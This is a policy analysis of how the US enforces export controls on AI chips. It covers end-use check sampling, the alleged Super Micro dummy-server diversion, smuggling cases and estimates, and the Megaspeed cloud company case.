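BIS accepted the recommendations but not the finding that its enforcement was inadequate, because the audit had looked at only one part of that work. In the Russia audit, it had also objected to comparing the number of checks with total exports, most of which are outside its jurisdiction or, like farm products, too harmless to inspect. That objection is reasonable, and a better comparison would use only shipments of controlled or otherwise sensitive goods, but neither audit gives that number.

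BIS also cited as evidence that its checks work the fact that almost 20 per cent of those related to Russia had a result other than favourable. Of the 676 checks, 38 (about 6 per cent) found signs of a violation, and 94 (about 14 per cent) were unverified, meaning that the officer could not complete the check. The unverified cases may include serious diversion, but they are weak evidence that checking works.

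The records behind the ratings are also incomplete. Auditors examined 157 of the Russia-related checks and found that supporting documents were missing from BIS's main system in 111 cases. When asked, specialists produced more documents for 79 of these, but for seven they could find nothing, not even the officer's report. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already stated in the subtitle of *Export Controls* (2004) that post-shipment checks provide "limited assurance" of proper use.

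### What a random sample can show

Suppose a data centre should have 10,000 servers, and 5 per cent of them are gone. An inspector picks one serial number at random from the manufacturer's list and asks to see that server. The chance that it is there is 0.95. If the inspector picks *n* numbers, the chance that every one of those servers is there is about 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of finding at least one gap is

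1 − 0.95ⁿ.

With 59 servers, this comes to just over 95 per cent. The same formula works for choosing sites to visit if the share of sites that divert goods replaces the share of missing servers.

| Actual situation | Random sample | Chance of finding at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent of a site's servers are missing | 59 servers | 95 per cent |
| 1 per cent of a site's servers are missing | 59 servers | 45 per cent |
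| 1 per cent of a site's servers are missing | 299 servers | 95 per cent |
| 3 per cent of sites divert goods | 50 sites | 78 per cent |
| 3 per cent of sites divert goods | 99 sites | 95 per cent |

For 95 per cent confidence, the number of checks needed is about three divided by the share one wants to detect, which gives 60 checks for a share of 5 per cent and 300 for 1 per cent.

The sample an inspector needs hardly depends on the size of the site, unless the site is small, in which case the inspector needs a somewhat smaller sample or can count everything. Sampling a large data centre therefore takes little work, but it can miss a large loss. If 1 per cent of 100,000 servers are missing, that is 1,000 servers, or 8,000 chips at eight to a server, and an inspector who checks 59 servers will probably find none missing.

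For the same reason, the auditors' percentages are a poor guide to whether BIS would notice a problem. If 3 per cent of shipments to China were diverted, 174 reliable random checks would almost certainly find at least one case. But they would find only about five on average, and tens of thousands of others would go undetected. A government could therefore learn from a few hundred visits that diversion exists and roughly how common it is. To stop most of it, the government would have to visit far more sites or rely on the fear of a visit to deter other companies.

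The arithmetic depends on four assumptions:

- The inspector chooses at random from a complete list of what should be there. Choosing from the shelves would never reveal a missing server.
- The site gives access to every unit the inspector picks.
- The inspector can tell whether each unit is the right one.
- Nobody moves the units afterwards, or shifts them between sites during a round of visits.

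BIS's checks don't meet the first assumption, because specialists pick the targets they consider riskiest. That probably finds more violations per visit, but it means nobody can use the 6 per cent rate of unfavourable results to estimate how common diversion is among exports in general.

### Dummy servers and the Super Micro case

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server manufacturer Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) with conspiring to send AI servers to China without a licence. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor and broker.

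The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the charges and stresses that they are only allegations. A company in Southeast Asia allegedly ordered servers in its own name, supported by false documents that presented it as the end user, then had the servers repackaged and sent to buyers in China. According to the department, the company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

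The manufacturer's compliance staff wanted to know where the servers were. The defendants allegedly responded by placing thousands of dummies, or non-working replicas, where the intermediary was supposed to be storing the real ones. The manufacturer audited one warehouse in August 2025. Some of the same dummies later reappeared at a Commerce Department inspection, after Sun and another broker had allegedly put labels and serial numbers on them. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates the inspection to December 2025 and adds that Sun allegedly made false statements to the department's officer.

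If the allegations are true, a larger sample would have made little difference. The formula treats each server as a separate chance to find something wrong, but an inspector fooled by the first replica will probably be fooled by the fifty-ninth if they are all made to the same pattern. Examining a few units thoroughly would be more useful, for example by switching them on and having them run a program, which a non-working replica cannot do.

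The other assumptions did not hold either. Advance notice gave the people at the warehouse time to prepare. On access, Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI*, reports prosecutors' claim that one of the company's auditors never examined the servers and was away enjoying entertainment that the intermediary had paid for, while Sun supplied photographs and videos. A sample that the inspected party chooses and photographs is not random.

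The December inspection also took place about seven months after the April and May shipments. Even if the officer had recognised every dummy, the real servers would already have been in China. Prosecutors have not said publicly how BIS rated the inspection, so the officer may not have been fooled. Surveillance cameras had recorded the preparations, and BIS was one of the agencies that investigated the case.

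Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. A judge is due to sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Sun's lawyer declined to comment. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April (Bloomberg, 2026, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*) and still denies the charges. His trial has been delayed until March 2027 (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). As of October, Chang had not appeared in court, and news reports mentioned no public reply. The claims about Liaw and Chang remain unproven.

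Super Micro is not a defendant. In a March letter, its chief executive called the company a victim of schemes that had deceived federal authorities and its own compliance team (Supermicro, 2026). *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that an investigation led by the company's independent directors found no evidence against current senior managers. The investigation did find employees who had failed to apply export controls properly. Circuit Magazine reported that the company dismissed some staff from sales, technical support and business development, but none from compliance.

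### Which changes would help most?

Serial-number records are probably the cheapest improvement. The manufacturer already numbers its servers, so the main expense is sending BIS a usable list and updating it when parts fail. With such a list, an inspector can ask to see a particular machine, and investigators can trace one that turns up in another country, as UNSCOM did with Iraqi equipment. A serial-number sticker proves little, since someone can move it to another box. A number read electronically from a running chip is better evidence, but reading it takes longer and requires the owner to unpack and connect the machine. Remote location checks might one day provide similar evidence without a visit.

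Inspectors can also check whether the buyer has enough power and data-centre space to run the servers. If, for illustration, a server costs $300,000 and needs 10 kilowatts, then $2.5 billion buys about 8,300 servers, which need about 83 megawatts. That is enough to show up clearly in a power contract. Few honest companies would leave equipment that expensive idle, so it would be suspicious if a buyer said after several months that the servers were still in their boxes. Prosecutors seem to think that the buyer's capacity mattered in the Super Micro case. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, reports a claim that Chang helped produce false leases so that the intermediary would appear to have enough data-centre space.

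Unannounced repeat visits make it harder for a site to prepare for an inspection or to move goods after it, but they take time that an officer could have spent at new sites. If 3 per cent of sites divert goods and every visit is reliable, visiting 50 different sites would find at least one diverter 78 per cent of the time. Visiting 25 sites twice would lower this to 53 per cent. But if diverters prepared so well for announced visits that an officer caught only one in ten of them, 50 announced visits would succeed only 14 per cent of the time, while reliable surprise visits to 25 sites would still succeed 53 per cent of the time. Surprise is therefore worth a considerable loss of coverage, provided that the host government agrees to it. BIS can't arrange that by itself, although the US government could make it a condition of selling chips to a country.

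The case for independent auditors rests on what allegedly happened inside Super Micro. According to the same summary, the compliance team became suspicious as the intermediary's orders grew, put shipments on hold and started audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington research institute, calls this a clear failure of self-policing and recommends stricter due diligence laws and more funding for BIS. That judgment is a little harsh on the compliance staff, since their doubts were apparently justified. On the prosecutors' account, the weakness was that people with an interest in the sales could overrule the staff.

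An outside auditor would help only if the people being audited could not choose, pay or entertain the auditor. BIS could keep a list of approved firms and assign them, with the exporter paying a fixed fee. This would reduce the work for BIS's small overseas staff, but it would make large sales slower and more expensive, and someone would still have to check the auditors occasionally.

Risk-based selection requires no extra visits, and BIS already tries to do it. The auditors found that methods varied among specialists, with some searching transactions from the past 12 months and others going back as far as five years. Most did not know or use the agency's main targeting guidelines, and none carried out a formal risk assessment. They searched millions of records by hand, in systems that could not combine data sources or raise automatic alerts. Better software would cost money but could improve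 every later visit. BIS says it is working on such tools as funding becomes available.

Funding for this work may grow. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585, according to GAO. The bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) lists $239 million for its defence-related work in 2026, compared with $117 million in 2024. In it, the bureau also promised more enforcement abroad. Those sums also pay for licence reviews and much else.

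Auditors asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check, but BIS refused because it thought a fixed number would push officers to rush their visits. The Super Micro allegations support that worry, since a hurried officer is easier to fool with a replica. But without some estimate, neither Congress nor BIS can tell whether a dozen officers are nearly enough or far too few. BIS could set aside perhaps one visit in ten for sites chosen at random from all buyers of a sensitive product, such as AI servers. At the 2025 rate, that would be about 180 visits a year. If officers examined the products thoroughly, those visits would be enough for a first rough estimate of how often the products go missing.

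## How have AI chips reached barred buyers, and how many?

Researchers have no random sample of buyers, so they have to use court cases, trade statistics and reports on the Chinese black market to estimate how many AI chips smugglers have taken to China. They also have to keep track of dates, because the United States has repeatedly changed which chips Chinese companies may buy.

### What the United States barred, and when

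In October 2022, BIS began to require a licence to export the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, to China, and it normally refused applications. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers slower versions, such as the A800, that stayed within the limits. When BIS tightened the limits a year later, the A800 needed a licence too, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before BIS restricted those as well in April 2025, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends.

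The United States lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025. Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales in China, according to CEIC's *China-US chip trade amid Nvidia's Trump deal*. The Chinese government then restricted imports of the H20.

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a more capable relative of the H100. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps total shipments of a chip to China at half of what American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must also test samples before each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

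The relaxation applies only to exports directly from the United States. A trader in Malaysia who asks to send an H200 on to China still faces a presumption of denial, and so does an American exporter selling to a Chinese company's data centre abroad. Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips remain barred. Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls* reports that approval hurdles in Washington and weak demand from Beijing have held back even H200 sales, so the rule may have done little to replace the black market.

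### Five American cases

Everything in this table is an allegation except the guilty pleas of Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global. The table does not include the larger Super Micro-linked case.

| Case | Route | Declared buyer | Quantity | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper (Hao Global) | US to Hong Kong through Singapore; later through Canada | An American user, then a Thai AI company | About 7,000 H100s and H200s ordered; 1,776 believed to have reached China | At least $160 million, including failed exports | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025; two others pleaded not guilty |
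| Tampa front company (Janford Realtor) | US to China through Malaysia and Thailand | The front company itself placed orders | 400 A100s exported; 10 supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s stopped | About $2 million to one supplier | Charges against four people, November 2025 |
| ALX Solutions | California to China through Singapore and Malaysia | Unnamed | About 1,600 H100s, and some gaming chips | Millions of dollars | Charges against two people, August 2025 |
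| Purported Thai buyers | US to China through Thailand (planned) | Companies in Thailand | 750 servers, then another 500; neither order succeeded | $170 million for the first order | Three people in court on a complaint, March 2026; formal charges due by June |
| Earthmade Computer | Los Angeles to China through Malaysia and Singapore | Users in Malaysia and Singapore | 27 servers in one documented order | More than $300 million in all | Owner arrested in October 2026 |

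The dollar values of these cases are not comparable. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* gives $160 million for everything that Hsu and others exported or tried to export. If 1,776 of about 7,000 chips arrived, the completed exports were worth only about a quarter of that. In the Thai case, apparently none of the $170 million order reached China.

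### What gave the schemes away

The Wire China reports that Hsu made his first purchase in October 2024, buying 60 baseboards (circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips) from the computer maker Lenovo for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States. A domestic sale would have needed no export licence and given BIS no foreign buyer to visit. A courier then flew the boards to Singapore and on to Hong Kong for the real customer, a company in Shenzhen. Nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo took part, and Lenovo says that Hsu falsified his identity and paperwork.

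For the next order, Hsu named a Thai AI company as the user, but BIS agents detained the shipment in Atlanta in February 2025. The group then allegedly used warehouses around New York, where workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Investigators found five relabeled shipments, which the shippers had allegedly declared as adapters and sent to Canada.

BIS learned of the warehouses in May 2025, when someone tipped it off about pallets of Nvidia chips in New Jersey that were bound for China. Two days later, an undercover agent went to look. BIS quietly removed the chips. The group apparently thought they had been stolen, and someone linked to the buyers paid a $1 million ransom into an account the government controlled. Fanyue Gong, who allegedly ran the relabelling, and Benlin Yuan, who allegedly organised an inspection of the supposedly stolen chips, have pleaded not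 guilty. Hsu was due to be sentenced in February 2026.

Erich Grunewald, who researches chip smuggling, told The Wire China that the person who reported the chips had no financial reason to do so. A bill in Congress would improve incentives for whistleblowers, and Grunewald suggests that they could receive a share of the penalty. This would cost less than employing more officers, but BIS would also have to sort through more bad tips.

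In the Thai case, three people allegedly supplied false end-user certificates for buyers in Thailand, but an unnamed seller's compliance controls stopped the $170 million order (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). A second attempt also failed. In messages included in the court records, one of the three told another to remove every mention of China from a sales pitch. Investigators could use the messages to show intent, but the company had stopped the order without them.

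The two outcomes suggest that much depends on the know-your-customer check, in which a supplier tries to establish who its customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. Both sellers received false information about the user. The cases don't show how often such checks succeed, because companies that turn away a suspicious buyer don't usually appear in court records.

The evidence against Earthmade's owner, Greg Lui, includes emails and bank records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). A packing list recorded 27 servers with H100 chips going to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, a co-conspirator allegedly emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. If so, the official had information that contradicted the American paperwork. The newspaper could not reach Lui for comment.

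Less is public about how investigators discovered the other two schemes. Gerut's *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (2025) reports only that law enforcement disrupted the Tampa group's third and fourth shipments. Hi-Network's *Chinese nationals accused of bypassing US export controls on AI chips* (2025) mentions that some of the money for ALX's shipments allegedly came from Hong Kong.

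The payments look odd in most of these cases. Hao Global received more than $50 million that originated in China, and the Tampa front company allegedly paid its suppliers with money wired from there. Earthmade's money came from Malaysia, the declared destination, but the senders were two shipment companies that were unlikely to need $176 million worth of servers themselves. A bank or a careful supplier might have noticed these payment patterns before the goods left. End-use checks abroad and trade statistics do not seem to have exposed any of the five schemes.

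Asian governments have also found shipments. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 30 AI servers worth about $12 million, which the shipper had declared as electrical components. They had seized 72 others in June. Malaysia has required permits for the export, transit and transshipment of American AI chips since 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026).

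Singapore does not enforce unilateral American controls, but its police have charged four people and four companies with fraud for allegedly telling server suppliers that Singaporean firms would be the end users (Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*). Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of Blackwell chips to China (Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*).

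In November 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre was one it had delivered to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte had obtained export permits and a signed promise not to resell to restricted destinations, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). A serial number quickly identified the first buyer, but only after someone had found the rack.

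### What customs data can show

Customs officers classify goods by tariff code, and the codes are much broader than the American control list. Heading 8471 covers computers of all kinds, so a laptop and a server full of H100s can both fall under it. Trade statistics also don't count chips inside finished products as chips. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) estimates that the United States must import about 15 per cent of the world's chip production, but the country reports only $40 billion in chip imports, or 3 per cent of the world total. Most of the rest presumably arrives inside phones, cars and computers.

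Taiwan exported about $1.9 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, 366 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gives $2.4 billion for the same month, perhaps because it used revised data or different codes. It also puts Malaysia's imports of graphics processors in the first four months of 2025 at $6.45 billion, more than in all of 2024. Both articles raise the possibility that smugglers were using Malaysia as a route to China.

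But Malaysia also had plenty of lawful uses for the hardware. The Taiwanese company Wiwynn had been assembling server racks in the state of Johor since 2023, and Super Micro's new capacity there could produce up to 5,000 racks a month (TrendForce, 2025). At about $550,000 of imported parts per rack, 5,000 racks could by themselves account for April's $2.74 billion. Cloud companies were also building data centres in Malaysia. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the country as on track to rank third in the world for data centres by 2026. Some buyers may also have rushed to import before an American rule planned for May.

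A rise in imports therefore shows little unless one also knows what left the country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 comparison of Chinese and Malaysian trade records. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

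The direction of the gap supports that reading. Selling chips under US export controls is legal in China, so a Chinese importer has little reason to hide the servers from customs, while the exporter in Malaysia has good reason to conceal where they are going, at least from American investigators.

But a less suspicious explanation is that importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they think the goods are going. If a factory in Johor sold servers to a dealer in Singapore, who resold them to China, China could count them as imports from Malaysia while Malaysia counted them as exports to Singapore. Researchers could test this by looking for the missing servers in Malaysia's exports to Singapore and Hong Kong. Some of the servers may also contain ordinary processors or chips that China could legally buy.

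If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of smuggled H100 servers at about $281,000 each, the price in the Earthmade order, it would amount to about 11,400 servers, or 91,000 chips. That is far more than the known court cases involving Malaysia suggest.

### Fifty shipments in trade records

Records of individual shipments can be more precise than national totals. For *Covert Compute*, C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, combined Southeast Asian trade records with Chinese government documents and company registers. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

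Investigators searched the records for restricted chips by name and followed them from one company to the next. The shipments included A100s, H100s and chips from the family used in the RTX 4090 gaming card, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Two companies dominated imports into Hong Kong. One of them traded $8.7 million of chips in a single day in March 2025, shortly before BIS tightened its controls. If that whole amount is part of the $13.4 million total, that day accounts for almost two-thirds of it.

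An earlier study used a similar method on a smaller scale. AEOW/INPACT's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) found six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060, bound for two Chinese companies.

Such searches miss any shipment whose paperwork doesn't name the chip. They would have missed the servers that Malaysian customs officers found labeled as electrical components, and the "adapters" in the Gatekeeper case. Among the records C4ADS did find, some expensive shipments had no recorded weight, freight or insurance cost, and some had suspiciously round values.

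Lawful trade can also look suspicious in the records. Vietnam has facilities for testing chips, so a company may have a good reason to ship chips there from Taiwan and then out again. A route through several countries is therefore weaker evidence than a named Chinese recipient.

C4ADS also searched Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) reports that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million, often as part of much larger orders. One state institute bought four A100s for a communications platform from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. These contracts are good evidence that Chinese institutions could still obtain the chips, but they don't show when the chips entered the country. An A100 bought in 2025 could have entered China before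 October 2022.

C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, which seems right. The $13.4 million it found is less than half a per cent of the gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs figures, so either most of the gap has an innocent explanation or the records that list restricted chips cover very little of the smuggling.

### Estimates of the total

Smuggling seems to have grown quickly after BIS tightened its rules in October 2023. That month, CNAS (2023), a report from the Center for a New American Security, warned that the growing number of controlled chips would create more opportunities for diversion. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee said there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before then. By mid-2024, journalists had interviewed people in eight separate networks, each of which provided evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million.

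Researchers have since tried to estimate the total. Some convert different chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by an H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. Epoch AI's figures imply that an A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a Blackwell B200 as about two and a half.

| Estimate | Period | Main basis | Median | 90 per cent range |
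|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | Number of sellers and their sales | About 140,000 chips | About 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | CNAS's estimate, projected forward | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | To the end of 2025 | Known cases; sellers and their sales | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) gives the 2024 range less precisely, as 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. The exact bounds in the table come from Epoch AI's account of the CNAS model. All three estimates cover hardware that entered China and exclude computing power that Chinese customers rented abroad.

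Much of the CNAS estimate depends on data from the Chinese resale market. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Listings that mentioned the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers could exaggerate their stock, and several brokers could advertise the same servers.

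The model multiplies the number of sellers by the chips each sells in a year. In Epoch AI's version for 2024, the number of sellers probably lies between 38 and 150, and annual sales per seller between 204 and 12,000 chips. The middle of each range, measured in ratios because the ranges are so wide, is about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips:

75 × 1,560 ≈ 117,000 chips.

Epoch AI also assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the estimate to roughly 143,000. But multiplying the two lowest values gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two highest gives 1.8 million. Both extremes are unlikely, but the width of the range shows that estimates based on seller counts are very uncertain.

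Epoch AI's other method started with cases in which prosecutors or journalists had alleged that chips were diverted or missing. These cases involved about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims and chips that never reached China, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and reporters had detected about 25 per cent of diverted chips, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 per cent.

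A simplified version shows how this works. Two cases, the Super Micro-linked one and the cloud company Megaspeed, make up 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents. Counting three-quarters of the first, half of the second and all of the others leaves about 191,000. If 80 per cent of that is accurate and detection is 25 per cent, the total is

191,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 611,000.

The estimate rises to about 1.5 million if the detection rate is 10 per cent and falls to 191,000 if it is 80 per cent. These two figures span nearly the whole range Epoch AI gives for this method, which is 180,000 to 1.6 million with a median of 530,000. The detection rate therefore affects the estimate more than any other input. Epoch AI based the rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and chip smuggling could easily be harder or easier to detect than either.

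The total also depends heavily on the largest case, which is linked to Super Micro and involves $2.5 billion worth of servers. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of these servers went to China, because prosecutors claim that most did. But prosecutors have given a specific figure for only $510 million worth. Counting only those servers would lower the simplified total from 611,000 to about 366,000.

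Epoch AI's resale method produced a median of 700,000, and combining the two methods gave 660,000. Their agreement is not independent confirmation, because both methods use some of the same journalism and may count some of the same chips. The three estimates in the table are not independent either, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS model of sellers.

Epoch AI also considers it almost certain that smugglers took more than 300,000 H100-equivalents to China. That seems too confident, since Epoch's own range for the case-based method starts at 180,000. A total in the hundreds of thousands still looks more likely than one in the tens of thousands. The Financial Times investigation *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (July 2025) found sales of over $1 billion in three months, and the gap in the Malaysian customs data points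 to a trade of similar size.

If the 660,000 figure is right, smuggled hardware made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and about 3 per cent of the world's. Smuggling on that scale would have weakened the controls considerably but not made them useless.

In November 2026, The Information reported that a network of companies in China and Singapore had helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters could not verify the allegations, according to Outlook India. If true, they would sharply raise the known total. The report covers more chips than all the cases on Epoch AI's list combined, although the two overlap because both involve Megaspeed.

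### Why prosecutions account for so few chips

Hao Global, the Tampa company and ALX together account for fewer than 4,000 chips on Epoch AI's list, while its median estimate for all smuggling is about 466,000. Prosecutors charged Earthmade's owner after Epoch AI published these figures. That case might add 8,500 chips if Earthmade's other servers cost about the same as the 27 in the documented order. With Earthmade included, the four cases would still make up less than 3 per cent of the estimate.

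Part of the gap comes from the delay between shipment and arrest. Lui's alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, but he was arrested in October 2026. A defence lawyer told Gerut that most such investigations take years, so prosecutors may still be working on many shipments from 2025.

Prosecutors also need defendants they can reach and evidence strong enough for court. A dealer in Shenzhen who sells smuggled chips commits no crime under Chinese law and is unlikely to come to the United States for trial, but a researcher can still count that dealer's stock from an advertisement. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* adds that smugglers often combine several methods, which makes evasion harder to detect and probably more common than officials suspect.

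This evidence doesn't prove that the higher estimates are correct. Court cases involve a few thousand chips, while one modelled estimate is several hundred thousand. The difference comes mostly from an assumption about how much smuggling goes undetected, together with two very large cases that no court has fully tested.

### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia disputes that smuggling happens on this scale. The company told The Information that it had seen no evidence of smuggling and called such claims "far-fetched", according to Head Topics. A spokesman quoted in Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* said Nvidia's export control system tracks even sales of older chips on the secondary market. The company also says its checks have helped bring smugglers to court.

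Hsu's guilty plea and Gigabyte's confirmation that its rack was in Shanghai make it hard to maintain the claim that there is no evidence. Nvidia may not have known about those shipments when it made its statements. It sells mostly to server makers and other partners, so it relies on them to know who the final customer is. Malaysia's trade minister has asked Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its know-your-customer records, which would let officials check them against what they find in local data centres (The Rakyat Post).

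Nvidia's stronger argument, made to The Wire China, is that building a data centre from smuggled parts would make no technical or economic sense, because data centres are complicated and the company provides no support or repairs for restricted products. Missing support probably does make smuggled chips less useful, especially in the newest systems, where dozens of chips have to work together. But buyers appear to pay for them anyway. Epoch AI reports that black market prices could be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if most of the chips ended up broken or idle.

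Lennart Heim, an independent policy analyst, partly agrees with Nvidia. He thinks schemes like Gatekeeper are unlikely to supply the hundreds of thousands of chips that leading AI companies need to train their models. But a research institute or military laboratory running simulations might need only a small cluster, and 1,776 chips would be plenty for that.

Nvidia replies that the Chinese military has more than enough domestic chips, and points to official guidelines and tenders that favour products such as Huawei's. This is a plausible description of policy, but Chinese institutions don't always follow it. In one tender that C4ADS found, a university that has supplied a state-owned warship designer asked for two Nvidia A800s and ten RTX 4090s. The stated purpose was to control a container terminal remotely.

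## What could each government see in the Megaspeed case?

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, is one of the two cases that dominate Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. Authorities in the United States, Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia have looked into the company, which denies wrongdoing. None had announced charges against it by early December 2026. Most official statements about the case date from November 2026, when the brief resignation of Nvidia's chief executive drew attention to it.

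Megaspeed began in 2023, when the Chinese gaming and cloud business 7Road split off its Singapore operation, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). Megaspeed set up a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in early 2024 and an Indonesian one that May. Speedmatrix imported servers with Nvidia chips and rented space for them in other companies' data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor. Megaspeed then sold the use of the chips to customers, most of them Chinese.

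American investigators suspect that some of the chips went on to China without a licence. They also suspect that Megaspeed was in practice a Chinese company, which would have made its purchases illegal even if every chip stayed in Johor. But US rules at the time generally allowed renting out the chips to Chinese customers from a data centre abroad.

### Where the $4.6 billion comes from

Most reports put Megaspeed's Nvidia imports at $4.6 billion, a figure from a December 2025 Bloomberg investigation that Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) summarises. The Financial Times later gave the same amount for a different period, using different records, according to NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*. Reuters has examined the company's internal contracts, according to Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell's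 $3.6 billion deals*.

| Original report | Amount | Period | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Nearly $2 billion of imports | June 2024 to June 2025 | Speedmatrix's shipments, from the data provider ImportGenius |
| Bloomberg | At least $4.6 billion of imports; 136,000 chips | 2023 to November 2025 | Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, from Big Trade Data |
| Financial Times | $4.6 billion of imports | December 2024 to December 2025 | Speedmatrix's purchases from one US server maker, from ImportGenius |
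| Reuters | $13.3 billion of contracts | 2024 and 2025 | 110 internal contract approvals |

These periods are hard to reconcile. If the first and third rows were both right, at least $2.6 billion of hardware would have reached Speedmatrix in the second half of 2025. But The New York Times found that Speedmatrix's shipments of advanced chips had stopped by late July. Bloomberg placed most of Megaspeed's purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a new American permit system was due to start. C4ADS credits the $4.6 billion to both Bloomberg and The New York Times and dates it from 2022, a year before Megaspeed existed.

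Bloomberg's figure is the most useful because Bloomberg also reports the number of chips. It works out to about $34,000 per chip, close to the cost per chip of Earthmade's H100 servers. The New York Times' total may be lower because the records were incomplete or because it left out Indonesia.

### Chips imported and chips seen

More than half of the 136,000 chips, or more than 68,000, were Blackwells. Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells when they visited Megaspeed's data centres, according to inventory details that Bloomberg obtained.

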